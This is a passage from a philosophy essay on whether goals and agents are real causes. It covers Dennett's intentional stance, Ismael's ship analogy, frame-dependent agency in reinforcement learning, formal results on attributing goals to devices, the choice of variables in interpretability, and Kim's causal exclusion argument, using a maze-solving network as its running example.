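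Dennett also cites the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work on patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. The two halves of such a patient's brain can have different information about the scene in front of them, yet the patient seems as unified as anyone else except in specially designed tests. Gazzaniga concluded, and Dennett agrees, that the unity of normal life is an illusion and that the normal mind is a bundle of partly autonomous systems that have trouble communicating.

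In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) takes "I" to refer to a self that, like beliefs in his earlier work, is an abstract object similar to a centre of gravity. He calls it a "theorist's fiction". Suppose a machine's centre of gravity followed exactly the same path as one iron atom in its crankshaft. It would still be a mistake to think the centre of gravity was that atom, and Dennett thinks looking for the self among the brain's cells is the same kind of mistake.

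He illustrates this with a machine that writes novels. It is not conscious, and its designers have not told it what to write. Its novel begins "Call me Gilbert" and reads like Gilbert's autobiography. Dennett then imagines the computer on wheels, with a television camera. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit with one in the story. If you shut it in a closet, it calls for help, and when you let it out, it sends you a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". Readers can treat the story as the robot's biography, although the computer does not know that it is creating a character, and Dennett adds that your brain doesn't know what it is doing either.

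The word "fiction" has misled some readers. In *Artifactual selves* (2016), Dennett says that he means something like the Equator, which is an abstraction, not an illusion. Such abstractions can appear in explanations. We can say that a lamp stays upright "because its centre of gravity is so low", and this explanation competes with "because it's nailed to the table", which is clearly causal. We can also manipulate a centre of gravity, for instance by pouring water out of a pitcher, but only by moving the water, so this does not answer the objection that such a point causes nothing.

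### A ship that steers by a map

The philosopher Jenann Ismael agrees that there is no inner theatre, but thinks the termites are the wrong comparison. She asks us to consider a ship, including its crew, instruments and computers. The crew take readings, and the equipment turns these into a position on a map of the surrounding waters. A computer compares the position with the destination, works out the possible routes and issues an order such as "head due north". The crew carry out the order without knowing where the ship is, then take new readings.

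No member of the crew is in charge, and searching the ship for an inner captain would be as hopeless as searching the brain for a self. Yet all the information comes together on the map, and the orders depend on what the map shows. In a termite colony, by contrast, each stream of information directly drives its own piece of behaviour. The map also lets the ship turn towards a harbour that its instruments cannot yet detect.

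On Ismael's reading, Dennett puts people in an odd position between the two. We collect information, build a picture of ourselves in the world and go through the steps of deliberating, but this produces only talk, while other systems move the body. She doubts that evolution would produce such resource-intensive equipment if it did nothing.

One could decide between these accounts by moving the marker on the ship's map ten miles east while leaving the sea and the instruments as they are. If the ship changes course, the map is controlling it, whereas if only the logbook changes, the map only describes the voyage.

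Everyday cases are better evidence that the self-model steers behaviour than the false-memory experiments Eronen cites. Those experiments help little because they changed what people reported, which would happen even if the self-model only commented on behaviour. Someone who misremembers the day of her flight will miss it. Someone who remembers promising to feed a neighbour's cat will go next door, though nothing he can see or hear at that moment prompts him to. Ismael thinks being able to make and keep promises is one of the main benefits of having an explicit record of our past. She seems to be right that the self-model steers some of what we do, and she accepts that a lot of behaviour bypasses it.

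Dennett may not have needed to disagree with Ismael. She points out that he has several "voices", and that he sometimes calls the machinery that produces the inner narrative a control centre. Even Gilbert's story has effects, since it gets the robot out of the closet. In a later reply to the philosopher Andrea Lavazza, Dennett describes rational choices as the work of "sub-personal agencies" spread across the brain in space and time. He wants to enlarge the self from a point without size to a "seat of agency" that could do this work. A ship with a map would fit that description quite well.

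Dennett and Ismael differ about what separates us from termites. In *Daniel C. Dennett*, Downes quotes Dennett as saying that a brain is about 100 billion neurons, each dumber than a termite and all more or less independent. Dennett says the difference is that human brains evolved together with culture, and that bringing up a child amounts to installing thousands of apps. Ismael suspects a deeper difference in how human minds are built, because nobody has managed to teach a human language even to our closest relatives. She thinks language depends on the ability to represent oneself explicitly.

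Her account gives a better reason than Dennett's to count a person as one causal unit. The ship has a single variable, the plotted position, and changing it redirects the whole crew at once. The termite colony, as both of them describe it, has no such variable.

### Can part of a brain believe something?

Dennett's talk of "agencies" inside the brain is open to an objection about language, which the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made at length in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They argue that words such as "believes", "decides" and "sees" make sense when applied to people and other animals, but not when applied to brains. They call applying such words to brains the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. It is a bit like saying that a plane's engine, rather than the plane, flies to Paris. They follow Ludwig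 Wittgenstein, who held that we can say such things only of a living human being and of what behaves like one.

Dennett replied in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007). He agreed that we should not confuse a person with the person's parts, a distinction he had drawn himself in the 1960s. But he denied that words like "believe" have to apply fully or not at all. A small child who says that her father is a doctor sort of believes it, though she has little idea of what doctors do. In the same way, part of a brain can have a simpler version of a belief or a goal. This is not circular, because each part does less than the whole person, and its own parts do less again, until we reach something so simple that a machine could obviously do it.

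This seems reasonable for the ship. The sailor who reads the compass does something narrower than navigating, and it helps to explain how the ship navigates. Bennett and Hacker might still be right about ordinary English, but that would not tell us much about causes. If a surgeon stimulates a patch of brain and the patient's arm moves, it moves whether or not we say that the patch "decided" anything.

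Dennett's reply calls the parts simple agents, but that does not show that each part is one causal unit. If agents can be made of simpler agents, a single body contains many candidates for that unit, and a person might also be part of something larger.

### Organisations as agents

In *How Digital Transparency Became a Force of Nature* (Scientific American, 2015), Dennett and the media scientist Deb Roy say that a human organisation is an agent composed of people. Like an animal, it acts to further its own welfare, and it needs something like a cell's membrane between its internal affairs and the public. This outer layer includes its public relations, marketing and legal departments.

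Dennett and Roy point out limits to the comparison between organisations and animals. Except in cancer, an animal's cells never act against the animal. An organisation's members have interests of their own and are curious about the wider world, so it has to worry about what they know and want. Churches and armies have often kept their members ignorant for this reason. One insider, Edward Snowden, disclosed secrets of America's National Security Agency and forced it to start defending itself in public.

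Dennett and Roy also say that organisations can have "superhuman memories, beliefs, plans, actions", and perhaps even superhuman values, just as ant colonies can do things that no single ant can. They do not say how to tell whether a particular group is one agent or several, or whether an organisation has a self as a person does. They write about groups of people and make no claim about groups of AI agents.

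Ismael's test for whether a group has attitudes of its own is whether it has a procedure for turning many opinions into one. For example, each justice of the US Supreme Court has a view about a case, but the court has no view until it issues a ruling. The ruling then changes what other people do, including people who never learn how each justice voted.

### Borrowed goals

Machines, like courts and companies, are made by people, and many philosophers have concluded that any goals a machine has are borrowed from us. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. On this view, the sentences in an encyclopedia have only *derived* intentionality, since they mean something only because people write and read them. A computer that answers questions from the encyclopedia is still just a tool. Our own thoughts have *original* intentionality, because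 they mean what they do without anyone's help. John Searle and Jerry Fodor both held this view.

Dennett rejected the distinction in *The Intentional Stance*, using the example of a drinks machine. A device in an American machine goes into a physical state he calls Q whenever someone puts in a quarter. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and we call those cases mistakes. Panama used to issue a coin, the quarter-balboa, that had the same effect. Dennett asks whether the device, once the machine is moved to Panama, is still making a mistake when it goes into Q for a quarter-balboa.

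Dennett's answer depends on why the machine is there. If a local drinks company chose it because it detects quarter-balboas, detecting them is now its job and American quarters are the fakes. If it arrived by accident, its first response to a Panamanian coin means nothing in particular. Nothing inside the machine determines what its response means. Fodor and Searle could accept all of this, since they thought machines have only derived intentionality, but they rejected Dennett's further claim that people are just more sophisticated versions of the same thing, and that there is no deeper fact about what our thoughts mean either.

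To make this more plausible, he asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a giant robot to carry it around until 2401. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans as circumstances change. It may have to deal with other robots, and it may come to pursue goals you never thought of. All of its goals derive from yours, at least to begin with. But biologists can describe us in much the same way, as machines that natural selection built because they preserved and copied genes. Our goals are then derived in the same sense as the robot's, and if ours are real anyway, having a designer does not stop the robot's goals from being real.

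This is a good argument against dismissing a machine's goals merely because someone built it. It does not show that any particular machine has goals, or that the meaning of a state causes what the machine does next. When the drinks company gives the machine its new job, state Q acquires a new meaning, but the next coin of either kind still releases a can as before. The new job does help explain why the company keeps and repairs the machine.

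### Counterfeit people

Nevertheless, Dennett warned against chatbots in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in *The Atlantic* published about a year before he died. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes its central claim, that AI programs that pass for real people are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and could destroy human freedom as well as economies. Dennett wanted the law to forbid making such programs. Schliesser's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) notes that he was scathing about the AI community, which included many of his admirers.

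Dennett compared the problem with forged money. Most of the world's banknotes carry a pattern that copying equipment can recognise, which has limited forgery to a nuisance. He proposed a similar watermark for the output of AI systems, with software in phones, computers and televisions that would warn people about fake messages. He also agreed with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that an AI should have to disclose that it is an AI.

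Some of this follows directly from his views on control. He feared that powerful people, companies and governments would use these systems to control our attention, and through it us, by exploiting our fears and anxieties. A chatbot can choose each message based on the person's last reply, which is the kind of feedback that control requires. A poster is more like a rifle bullet, since whoever printed it can't adjust it to each person who walks past. He had already argued in the Amherst lecture that we need to keep our thinking private from anyone who would turn us into puppets.

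The word "counterfeit" is harder to reconcile with the rest of his philosophy. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* points to his arguments about *zombies*, imaginary beings that are like conscious people in every observable way but are not conscious. Dennett thought no such difference could exist, so it is unclear how he could call something a fake if it talks just like a person.

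Dennett has a reasonable answer, because a program that passes for a person in a chat window matches a person only over a narrow range of behaviour. Longer trials, or trials in other settings, may reveal differences. But a perfect copy of a 20-dollar bill would still be a forgery because of who printed it, and Dennett's robot was supposed to show that that kind of origin cannot disqualify a mind. The comparison with money therefore supports a disclosure rule better than the claim that the program has no beliefs.

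In the essay, Dennett also worried that people find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sense, which is consistent with *True Believers*. For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) had trained the language model GPT-3 further on Dennett's writings to see whether it could produce expert-quality philosophy. If such a model writes a convincing paragraph about free will, readers will naturally assume that it believes what it says. On Dennett's theory, they would be right only if that assumption also predicted what the model did on many other occasions.

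## The view that causal units are stipulated

Dennett left some choices to the observer. Brown and Jones could choose between their accounts of Ella only on practical grounds, and the drone's feedback loop did not determine whether the controller was the operator or the operator together with the panel. Supporters of the stipulation view think that every claim about what causes what depends on a choice of this kind, including every claim that an agent's goal caused its behaviour.

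### Picking out the cause

John Stuart Mill noticed in *A System of Logic* (1843) that when a man slips on a ladder and falls to his death, people call the slip the cause and leave out his weight, although he would not have fallen without it. Mill thought that the real cause was all the conditions together, and that people mention whichever one suits the conversation.

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined visitors from Venus who watch a forest burn and say that the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere caused the fire. We would sooner blame a dropped match, because we take the oxygen for granted. In a 1984 paper, Putnam argued that the causal structure of the physical world is not itself physical, since the line between a cause and a background condition depends on what people already know and why they are asking.

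The ladder and fire examples support only the modest conclusion that interests decide which cause gets mentioned. The forest would not have burned if either the oxygen or the match had been missing, so both are causes by Woodward's definition. The Venusians can agree with us about what would happen if somebody removed one of them. The stipulation view requires interests to play a role earlier, when someone decides what counts as one item.

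Huw Price went further in "Causal Perspectivalism" (2007). He argued that we see causes as coming before their effects because we are agents who deliberate about the future and treat the past as fixed. Creatures who deliberated in the opposite direction of time would see causation running the other way, and nothing in physics would show that either of us was wrong. If Price is right, causation depends on a perspective, but it is one that all humans share and that none of us can swap for another. So his view doesn't imply that two engineers could draw the boundaries of one network differently and both be right about what causes its behaviour.

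### Permissive, relative and practical versions

People who say that describers fix the causal units may mean any of three things, and they are not equally plausible.

According to the *permissive* version, any way of dividing the world into causes is as good as any other. Suppose someone defines a variable L for the maze network that is 1 if the network's activations show the cheese pattern and a certain street lamp in Lisbon is on, and 0 otherwise. L has two values, which is all Woodward's definition requires of a variable. But the effect of changing L from 1 to 0 depends on how it is changed. The marker turns right if the engineer overwrites the activations, but carries on to the left if somebody switches off the lamp. L is therefore a poor choice of variable for anyone who wants to steer the marker. A defender of the permissive version could reply that steering the marker is only one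 interest among many. This is true, but the defender would then be ranking variables by how well they serve an interest, and the permissive version does not allow any ranking.

The *relative* version is more careful. It holds that once someone has fixed a frame, the world settles what causes what within it, and it takes no position on which frame to use. Exercise and body temperature provide an example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each unit of exercise warms the body directly by 6 hundredths of a degree and also produces 2 units of sweat, each of which cools it by 3 hundredths:

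temperature change = 6 × exercise − 3 × sweat, where sweat = 2 × exercise.

The total effect of exercise on temperature is zero however hard the person works. In a model that contains only these two variables, no intervention on exercise changes the temperature, so exercise is not a cause. In a model that also includes sweat, we can use a drug to hold sweat at zero. Each unit of exercise then raises the temperature by 0.06 degrees, so exercise is a cause.

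The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that Woodward's definition therefore makes causation depend on who is choosing the variables. Woodward replied in 2008 that exercise is a *contributing cause* of temperature, without qualification, as long as it meets the definition in some set of variables, known or unknown. On this view, exercise is still a cause even if a poor choice of variables hides it. He accepted that whether something is a *direct* cause depends on the set of variables, because someone may always discover a further step between two of them.

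This seems right about exercise, but it means a person could correctly believe that exercise affects temperature without having heard of sweating, and so without knowing how to use exercise to change temperature. Woodward's definition was supposed to connect knowing that X causes Y with knowing how to change Y by changing X. The reply also takes X and Y as given. It implies that X causes Y whatever else we put in the model, but it doesn't settle whether "exercise" or "wanting the cheese" was a sensible choice of X.

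Causal claims could be relative to a frame without anyone inventing the causes. A passenger walking forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Both figures are correct and measurable. Someone who believes that goals are real could therefore accept that causal claims are relative to a frame and say that goals are as real as velocities.

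The comparison is good but limited. Physicists have a rule for converting a velocity in one frame into a velocity in another (here, add 30), but nobody has such a rule for agents. Some physical facts are also the same in every frame, such as whether the passenger bumps into the door. For agents, the best candidates for such facts are the results of interventions, since overwriting the activations turns the marker right wherever we draw the agent's boundary.

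The *practical* version adds that some frames serve a given purpose better than others. To redirect the marker in a maze she has never seen, the engineer would rather have the single variable G (cheese or water) than a list of 32,768 activations with no indication of which ones matter. She chose the purpose but not which variable would serve it, and she could easily have been wrong about that. This version makes so much depend on how the world is that many self-described realists about causes could accept it.

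### Agency as relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the fullest statement of the stipulation view for agents. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, as with the maze network. They take four conditions from earlier work in philosophy and biology. A system is an agent if and only if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

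They illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person feels their way with a stick, we might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The same choice arises for a learning program, which may consist of a neural network and a random number generator. We can draw the boundary around all of it, or around only the last few layers of the network, in which case the earlier layers belong to the environment and supply the agent's inputs. The computer scientist Nan Jiang proved that this choice can change important quantities, including which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best.

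The second condition is that a thing must originate its movement rather than only be moved by outside forces. A bird that flaps its wings meets this condition, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Abel and colleagues argue that whether something meets the condition depends on which causal variables we include. They take this point from Zachary Kenton and others, who acknowledge it about their own method for finding agents in causal models. For example, if a model includes only the room's temperature and the state of the boiler, we might say that the switching starts with the thermostat. If we add a variable for the householder who sets the dial, the thermostat looks more like something that passes on her decision.

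Goals cause the most trouble, because we can describe anything with outputs as if it had one. We could say that a broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face a precise version of this problem. If the reward is always zero, every action is equally good, so a zero reward is consistent with anything the system does. To exclude such answers, researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Whether they credit the thermostat with a goal may then depend on which principle they adopt.

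Abel and colleagues discuss adaptation using a fixed rule that assigns an action to each input. The rule adapts in the sense that its output changes when the input changes, but its response to any given input never changes. The maze network with frozen weights is a rule of this kind. It goes left in one maze and right in another, but always goes the same way in the same maze.

These four arguments are not equally strong. Moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about, so a different answer is no surprise. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

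Everyone can agree that the network's moves vary with the picture and that its rule stays the same, so the argument about adaptation is only over which of these facts to call "adaptive". The arguments about the source of action and the goal are more substantive, because two people can use the same words about the same system and still reach different conclusions.

Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical for now. They do not define a frame mathematically or prove their claim. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a rule for choosing, with frames ranked by how well they predict or explain. This is hard to reconcile with their calling the choices "arbitrary". If predictive power can rank frames, choosing one is no more arbitrary than choosing a map. Their arguments support the relative version of the view, but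 their suggestion about usefulness fits the practical version better.

### A goal for every device

In Dennett's example, a lectern's staying put could be explained by its believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical counterpart in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who cannot look inside a device but knows the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs. The theorist wants to know whether the device acts as a perfectly rational agent would, given some goal and some beliefs.

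The theorist represents a device's goal and beliefs together as an imaginary environment. This environment receives the device's outputs, sends it inputs, and at each step may register a "success", which the device never sees. The device's supposed goal is to maximize the probability of at least one success. If no other device would do better in that environment, the theorist may consistently treat this one as believing it is in that environment and wanting to succeed. The imaginary environment need not resemble the real one.

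Every device passes this test for some environment. In an environment where success never happens, all devices do equally badly, so each is as good as possible. As with the reward of zero, we learn nothing about a device from its passing in this case. Attributions are more interesting when they single out one behaviour as better than all others.

Suppose a device can print 0 or 1 at each step and always prints 0. Its environment registers success with probability 3/4 at each step until the device prints a 1, after which success is impossible. Because the device never prints a 1, the probability that it has succeeded within n steps is 1 − (1/4)ⁿ, which exceeds 98 per cent after three steps and approaches 1 as n grows. A device that always prints 1 succeeds with probability 3/4, because the first success signal arrives at the same moment as the first output and so it gets only one chance. A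 device that tosses a fair coin at each step succeeds with probability 6/7. Always printing 0 is the only behaviour that succeeds with probability 1, since any device that might print a 1 could do so before its first success and lose any further chance of it.

The same trick works for any deterministic device, one whose inputs fix its outputs. The environment gives the device a chance of success only as long as it does exactly what it was going to do anyway. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves this and also proves the converse, that no environment singles out a device that behaves randomly. A random device's chance of success is an average of the chances that various deterministic devices would have, so at least one of those devices must do at least as well. A goal and a set of beliefs can therefore uniquely specify a behaviour if and only if it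 is deterministic.

McGregor and colleagues call this, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". The theorist in this story already knows what the device would do in every possible situation, and even that is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. So no amount of observing behavior would distinguish agents from everything else.

Whether a goal uniquely specifies a system's behaviour can also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random. If we count the random-number generator as part of the chatbot, its behaviour is random and no goal uniquely specifies it. If we treat the random numbers as inputs from outside, the same chatbot is deterministic and some goal uniquely specifies its behaviour.

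Requiring that a device's supposed beliefs change sensibly over time doesn't exclude the silly attributions. McGregor and colleagues prove that the beliefs can always follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, provided that the device is also treated as assuming at each step that it has not yet succeeded. This assumption makes sense because only one success counts, so nothing the device does afterwards matters.

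They illustrate it with a second environment for the device that always prints 0. This environment rewards 0s until the first success and only 1s after that. After watching one step, an observer should think that a success has probably already happened, and that always printing 1 from then on has a 15/16 chance of bringing a success, against 13/16 for always printing 0. But a further success is worth nothing, so the device is right to keep printing 0s. Always printing 0 is the uniquely best behaviour in both environments. A theorist can therefore attribute either of two quite different pictures of the world to the device, and no observation of its behaviour will give a reason to prefer one over the other.

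The result changes if the theorist compares a device only with others that have the same limitations. For example, a driver with no memory needs to take the second exit on a motorway where all the exits look alike. He never gets off if he always continues, and he leaves at the first exit if he always turns. Among drivers without memory, the uniquely best policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which leads to the right exit one time in four. But the driver's supposed beliefs no longer update in the way just described.

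This does not make all attributions equally good. McGregor and colleagues say they have no way yet to rank them, and suspect that limits on memory and computation will be important. Dennett's criterion from *Real Patterns* already helps to rank them. Describing an environment that rewards the maze network for doing exactly what it does would require specifying the right move for every possible picture. That is no shorter than describing the network's behaviour directly, whereas "It wants the cheese" takes four words. The theorem also concerns only behaviour. An engineer who overwrites some of the network's activations has evidence that the theorist lacks, and two attributions that fit the behaviour equally well may not fit her findings equally well.

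### Who chooses the variables inside a network?

Researchers still have to make choices when they look inside a network. According to a 2026 argument, the causal variables in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, are irreducibly subjective. Researchers have to specify the variables before they can draw a causal diagram or calculate an effect, and the mathematics of causation neither supplies nor checks them.

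The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán had raised the same difficulty about medicine in 2016. We cannot sensibly ask whether obesity causes death until we say how people's weight would change and over how long. People can lose weight through dieting, surgery or illness, and these may affect their lifespan differently. Similarly, a researcher who reports that one component makes a language model truthful has to decide what counts as truthful. One who studies a model's written reasoning has to decide whether the unit is a word, a sentence or a whole step.

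Automatic methods for discovering variables do not avoid the problem, because somebody still chooses the data and the assumptions. Mathematical precision does not avoid it either, because researchers who put no limit on how they match a network's states to variables can match any network to any algorithm. According to this argument, a person has to look at examples and judge whether the variable means what its name suggests. The recommended remedy is to define each variable in ordinary language, have people check samples by hand, and publish the labelling procedure along with the code. The model is the physician John Snow, who went door to door during the London cholera outbreak of 1854 to find out which company supplied each household's water.

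This is good advice, but it is a reason not to call the choice "subjective". If checking a hundred samples can reveal that a definition of truthfulness is bad, then some definitions are better than others. Similarly, Snow had to decide that the water company was worth recording, and nobody could have derived that from a formula. But which company served which house was a fact, and people with one supplier really did die more often. The argument establishes that people must use judgement to choose variables, which is already part of the practical version of the stipulation view.

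Can anything more definite guide that judgement? Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, grants that researchers who use different variables may reach different conclusions about what causes what. He assumes that some choices are nevertheless better for causal analysis and proposes criteria for finding them. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven:

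- It should be clear what would happen if someone intervened on the variable.
- Changing it should have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
- It should be possible, at least in principle, to change it whatever values the others have.
- The variables should satisfy the causal Markov condition, which says that once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its own effects.
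- The relationships between causes and effects should be as close to deterministic as possible.
- They should also be stable when background conditions change.
- The resulting diagram should represent correctly what depends on what.

"Obesity" does poorly on the first criterion unless we specify how the weight is to change. The variable involving the street lamp in Lisbon fails the second. Under the third, "the chip is red" and "the chip is scarlet" should not be separate variables in one model, because nobody can make a chip scarlet without making it red.

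Woodward justifies these criteria as means to an end, since variables that meet them are more useful for finding out what causes what. So he answers the permissive version by adopting something like the practical one, although he would not say that describers make the causes. Whether interventions on a variable have unambiguous effects does not depend on us, even though we choose the aim of causal explanation.

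Rice objects that the criteria help only people who want causal explanations, and that scientists have other aims too. He also thinks that what scientists can measure and calculate limits their choice of variables before any of these criteria apply, which he calls the "tyranny of availability". We should therefore be slow to conclude that the variables in a successful model are the natural ones, since they may only be the best of those available. For example, an engineer who finds a "cheese" variable in the maze network with the only tool she has might have found a better one with another tool.

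### Scarlet, red and the right level

A goal is a much coarser description of a network than its activations are, and anyone who explains a left turn by the network's goal presumably thinks the coarser description is at least sometimes better. Woodward argued for this using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Did it peck because the chip was scarlet or because it was red?

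Red seems the better answer, since any other shade of red would have done as well. Woodward explains this by *proportionality*, which requires changes in the cause to line up with changes in the effect. Every change in the variable "red or not red" goes with a change between pecking and not pecking, but if the variable lists every shade separately, many changes in it, such as from scarlet to crimson, make no difference. Philosophers also use proportionality to argue that the causal role of brain states does not prevent beliefs from being causes.

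Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that this argument works only because we compared red with the wrong alternative. Suppose the variable has just two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing the chip from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and changing it back restarts it. This variable corresponds to pecking as perfectly as "red or not red" does, so proportionality gives us no reason to prefer red.

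The obvious repair, requiring the variable to cover all the ways the pigeon might come to peck, selects a kind of variable that no scientist uses in explanations. The requirement favors red over scarlet and cyan, but it also rules out red, because the pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electric current. The variable that meets the requirement is "on" if the pigeon sees red or any of these other things happens, and "off" otherwise. Ecologists, for example, explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, not by the fact that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit flu.

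A defender of Woodward might then appeal to stability. The pigeon will peck at red only if there is light and its optic nerve works. The long variable requires those conditions plus whatever food and tickling require, such as moving air to carry the smell. Red depends on fewer conditions, which counts in its favour. But Franklin-Hall shows that we can get round this too by writing the conditions into the variable, so that it is "on" if the pigeon sees red in good light with a working optic nerve, or smells food in moving air, and so on. No change in the background can break the link between this variable and pecking, because the variable already includes the background. From the variable being "on", we now learn little more than that the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it pecks.

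Franklin-Hall accepts that both red and scarlet are causes by Woodward's definition. She objects that he allows so many variables that nothing in his theory picks out the moderately coarse ones scientists use. The maze network raises the same problem. "It wants the cheese" is a coarser description than one exact pattern of activations and a finer one than a list of every circumstance in which the marker would turn left, and all three count as causes by Woodward's definition.

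She considers two ways to limit the variables. One is to admit only *natural* properties, those that mark real divisions in the world, as David Lewis proposed. She is wary of this because we would probably find out which properties are natural by looking at which ones scientists use, and that is what we were trying to explain. The other is to appeal to human interests or practices. John Campbell prefers variables that we can already manipulate. He favours psychological explanations of what people do because we can change a person's behaviour much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons.

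Campbell's rule is harder to accept for trained networks. An engineer with access to a model's weights can overwrite activations about as easily as she can type a sentence, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer goals to activations as causes, though it gives a strong one to someone who can reach the model only through a chat window. It would be odd if the real causes of the model's behaviour depended on who had access to the weights, so the rule is more convincing as advice about which causes to mention than as an account of what the causes are.

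In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald defends proportionality against Franklin-Hall. She holds that a variable must have a value for every relevant possibility in the situation, and that no two of its values can hold at once. Chips come in many colours, so we should not use a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan, because it has no value for a beige chip. But if the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, those two values cover every relevant possibility, and the chip's being scarlet is the proportional cause.

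People seldom state which possibilities count, but McDonald thinks listeners fill them in, as they do in any conversation. If we hear that Socrates died because he drank hemlock, we take the alternative to be that he drank none, not that he ate the leaves. She also assumes that the values of one variable are properties of the same type, such as colours, which would exclude food and tickling from the pigeon's variable. This rules out Franklin-Hall's longer variables, but only because somebody has already decided which properties belong to one type.

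So proportionality can favour red over scarlet only relative to a range of possibilities. That range affects whether we call the maze network's goal the cheese or the yellow thing. If some mazes also contain a lemon, at most one of those descriptions will match the marker's moves. Someone has to decide whether mazes with lemons count, and the people who know where the network will run are best placed to do so.

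## Whether the mechanism leaves a goal anything to cause

Suppose the people who run the maze network agree to describe its goal as reaching the cheese. Anyone with the network's weights can still compute its next move without mentioning cheese. If the activations are enough to move the marker, it is hard to see what the goal causes.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, whose Harvard talk prompted "Two Black Boxes", turned this worry into an argument against the popular view that mental states cause behaviour and yet are distinct from brain states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as four claims, each plausible on its own, that apparently cannot all be true:

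- *Mental causation*: some events have mental causes.
- *Physical completeness*: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- *Irreducibility*: the mental causes of behaviour are distinct from its physical causes.
- *Exclusion*: no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.

A house fire is overdetermined if someone drops a lit match in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof, because two independent processes lead to the same fire. A goal and the activations that realise it are not independent. Philosophers say the goal *supervenes* on the activations, meaning it cannot differ unless they differ too. A dot-matrix print of the Mona Lisa supervenes on its dots in the same sense.

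Suppose the marker turns left at a fork. The activations halfway through the network, together with the weights that come after them, are sufficient for the turn. If the goal is distinct from those activations and the turn is not overdetermined, then by the exclusion principle the goal did not cause the turn. Calling the goal a partial cause doesn't help, because Kim also gives a stronger form of the principle, which says that an event with one sufficient cause has no other cause of any kind.

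Philosophers defend physical completeness for people by appealing to conservation laws and the progress of neuroscience, but anyone can check it for the network by rerunning the arithmetic. Someone who thinks the network's goal is a real cause therefore can't reject completeness, and has to reject either irreducibility or exclusion.

Rejecting irreducibility means saying that the goal is the pattern of activations and therefore causes whatever the pattern causes. Hilary Putnam objected that very different brains can be in the same mental state. A shark and a person can both be hungry for fish, though their neurons do different things. Similarly, a second network trained from different random weights might seek cheese with quite different activations. We could identify the goal with the whole set of patterns that play the same role, but then we would have to ask whether the set causes anything,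 or only the pattern present at the time.

The same argument applies to the activations. An activation is a number, which a chip stores as electric charges, and different chips can store the same number in different ways. The charges are sufficient for what the chip does next, so by the same reasoning the activations cause nothing. If something more basic underlies the charges, the charges cause nothing either. Philosophers have raised the same worry about the causes that biologists, geologists and economists study. Nobody can therefore use exclusion to show that the activations cause the behavior instead of the goal, unless they can explain why the argument rules out the goal but not the activations. This does not tell us which of the four claims is false.

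### Being enough and making the difference

Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red is a counterexample to the exclusion principle as well as a puzzle about levels. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet chip, the chip's being scarlet is sufficient for the peck, and its being red supervenes on its being scarlet. The exclusion principle therefore implies that the chip's being red did not cause the peck. This is very hard to believe, because the pigeon was trained to peck at red things.

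Yablo's requirement that a cause be proportional to its effect explains what went wrong. Roughly, one property *screens off* a more specific one if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked a crimson chip, but "coloured" does not screen off red, because the pigeon would not have pecked a blue one. Red therefore has the right amount of detail to be proportional to the pecking.

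Yablo applied this to minds by supposing that mental states are related to brain states as red is to scarlet. The comparison is doubtful for networks. Anything scarlet must be red, whatever else is true, but a pattern of activations that sends one network to the cheese might not do so in another whose later weights are different.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, keep Yablo's idea without the comparison. They say that a property F makes the difference to an effect G if two conditions hold:

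1. In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

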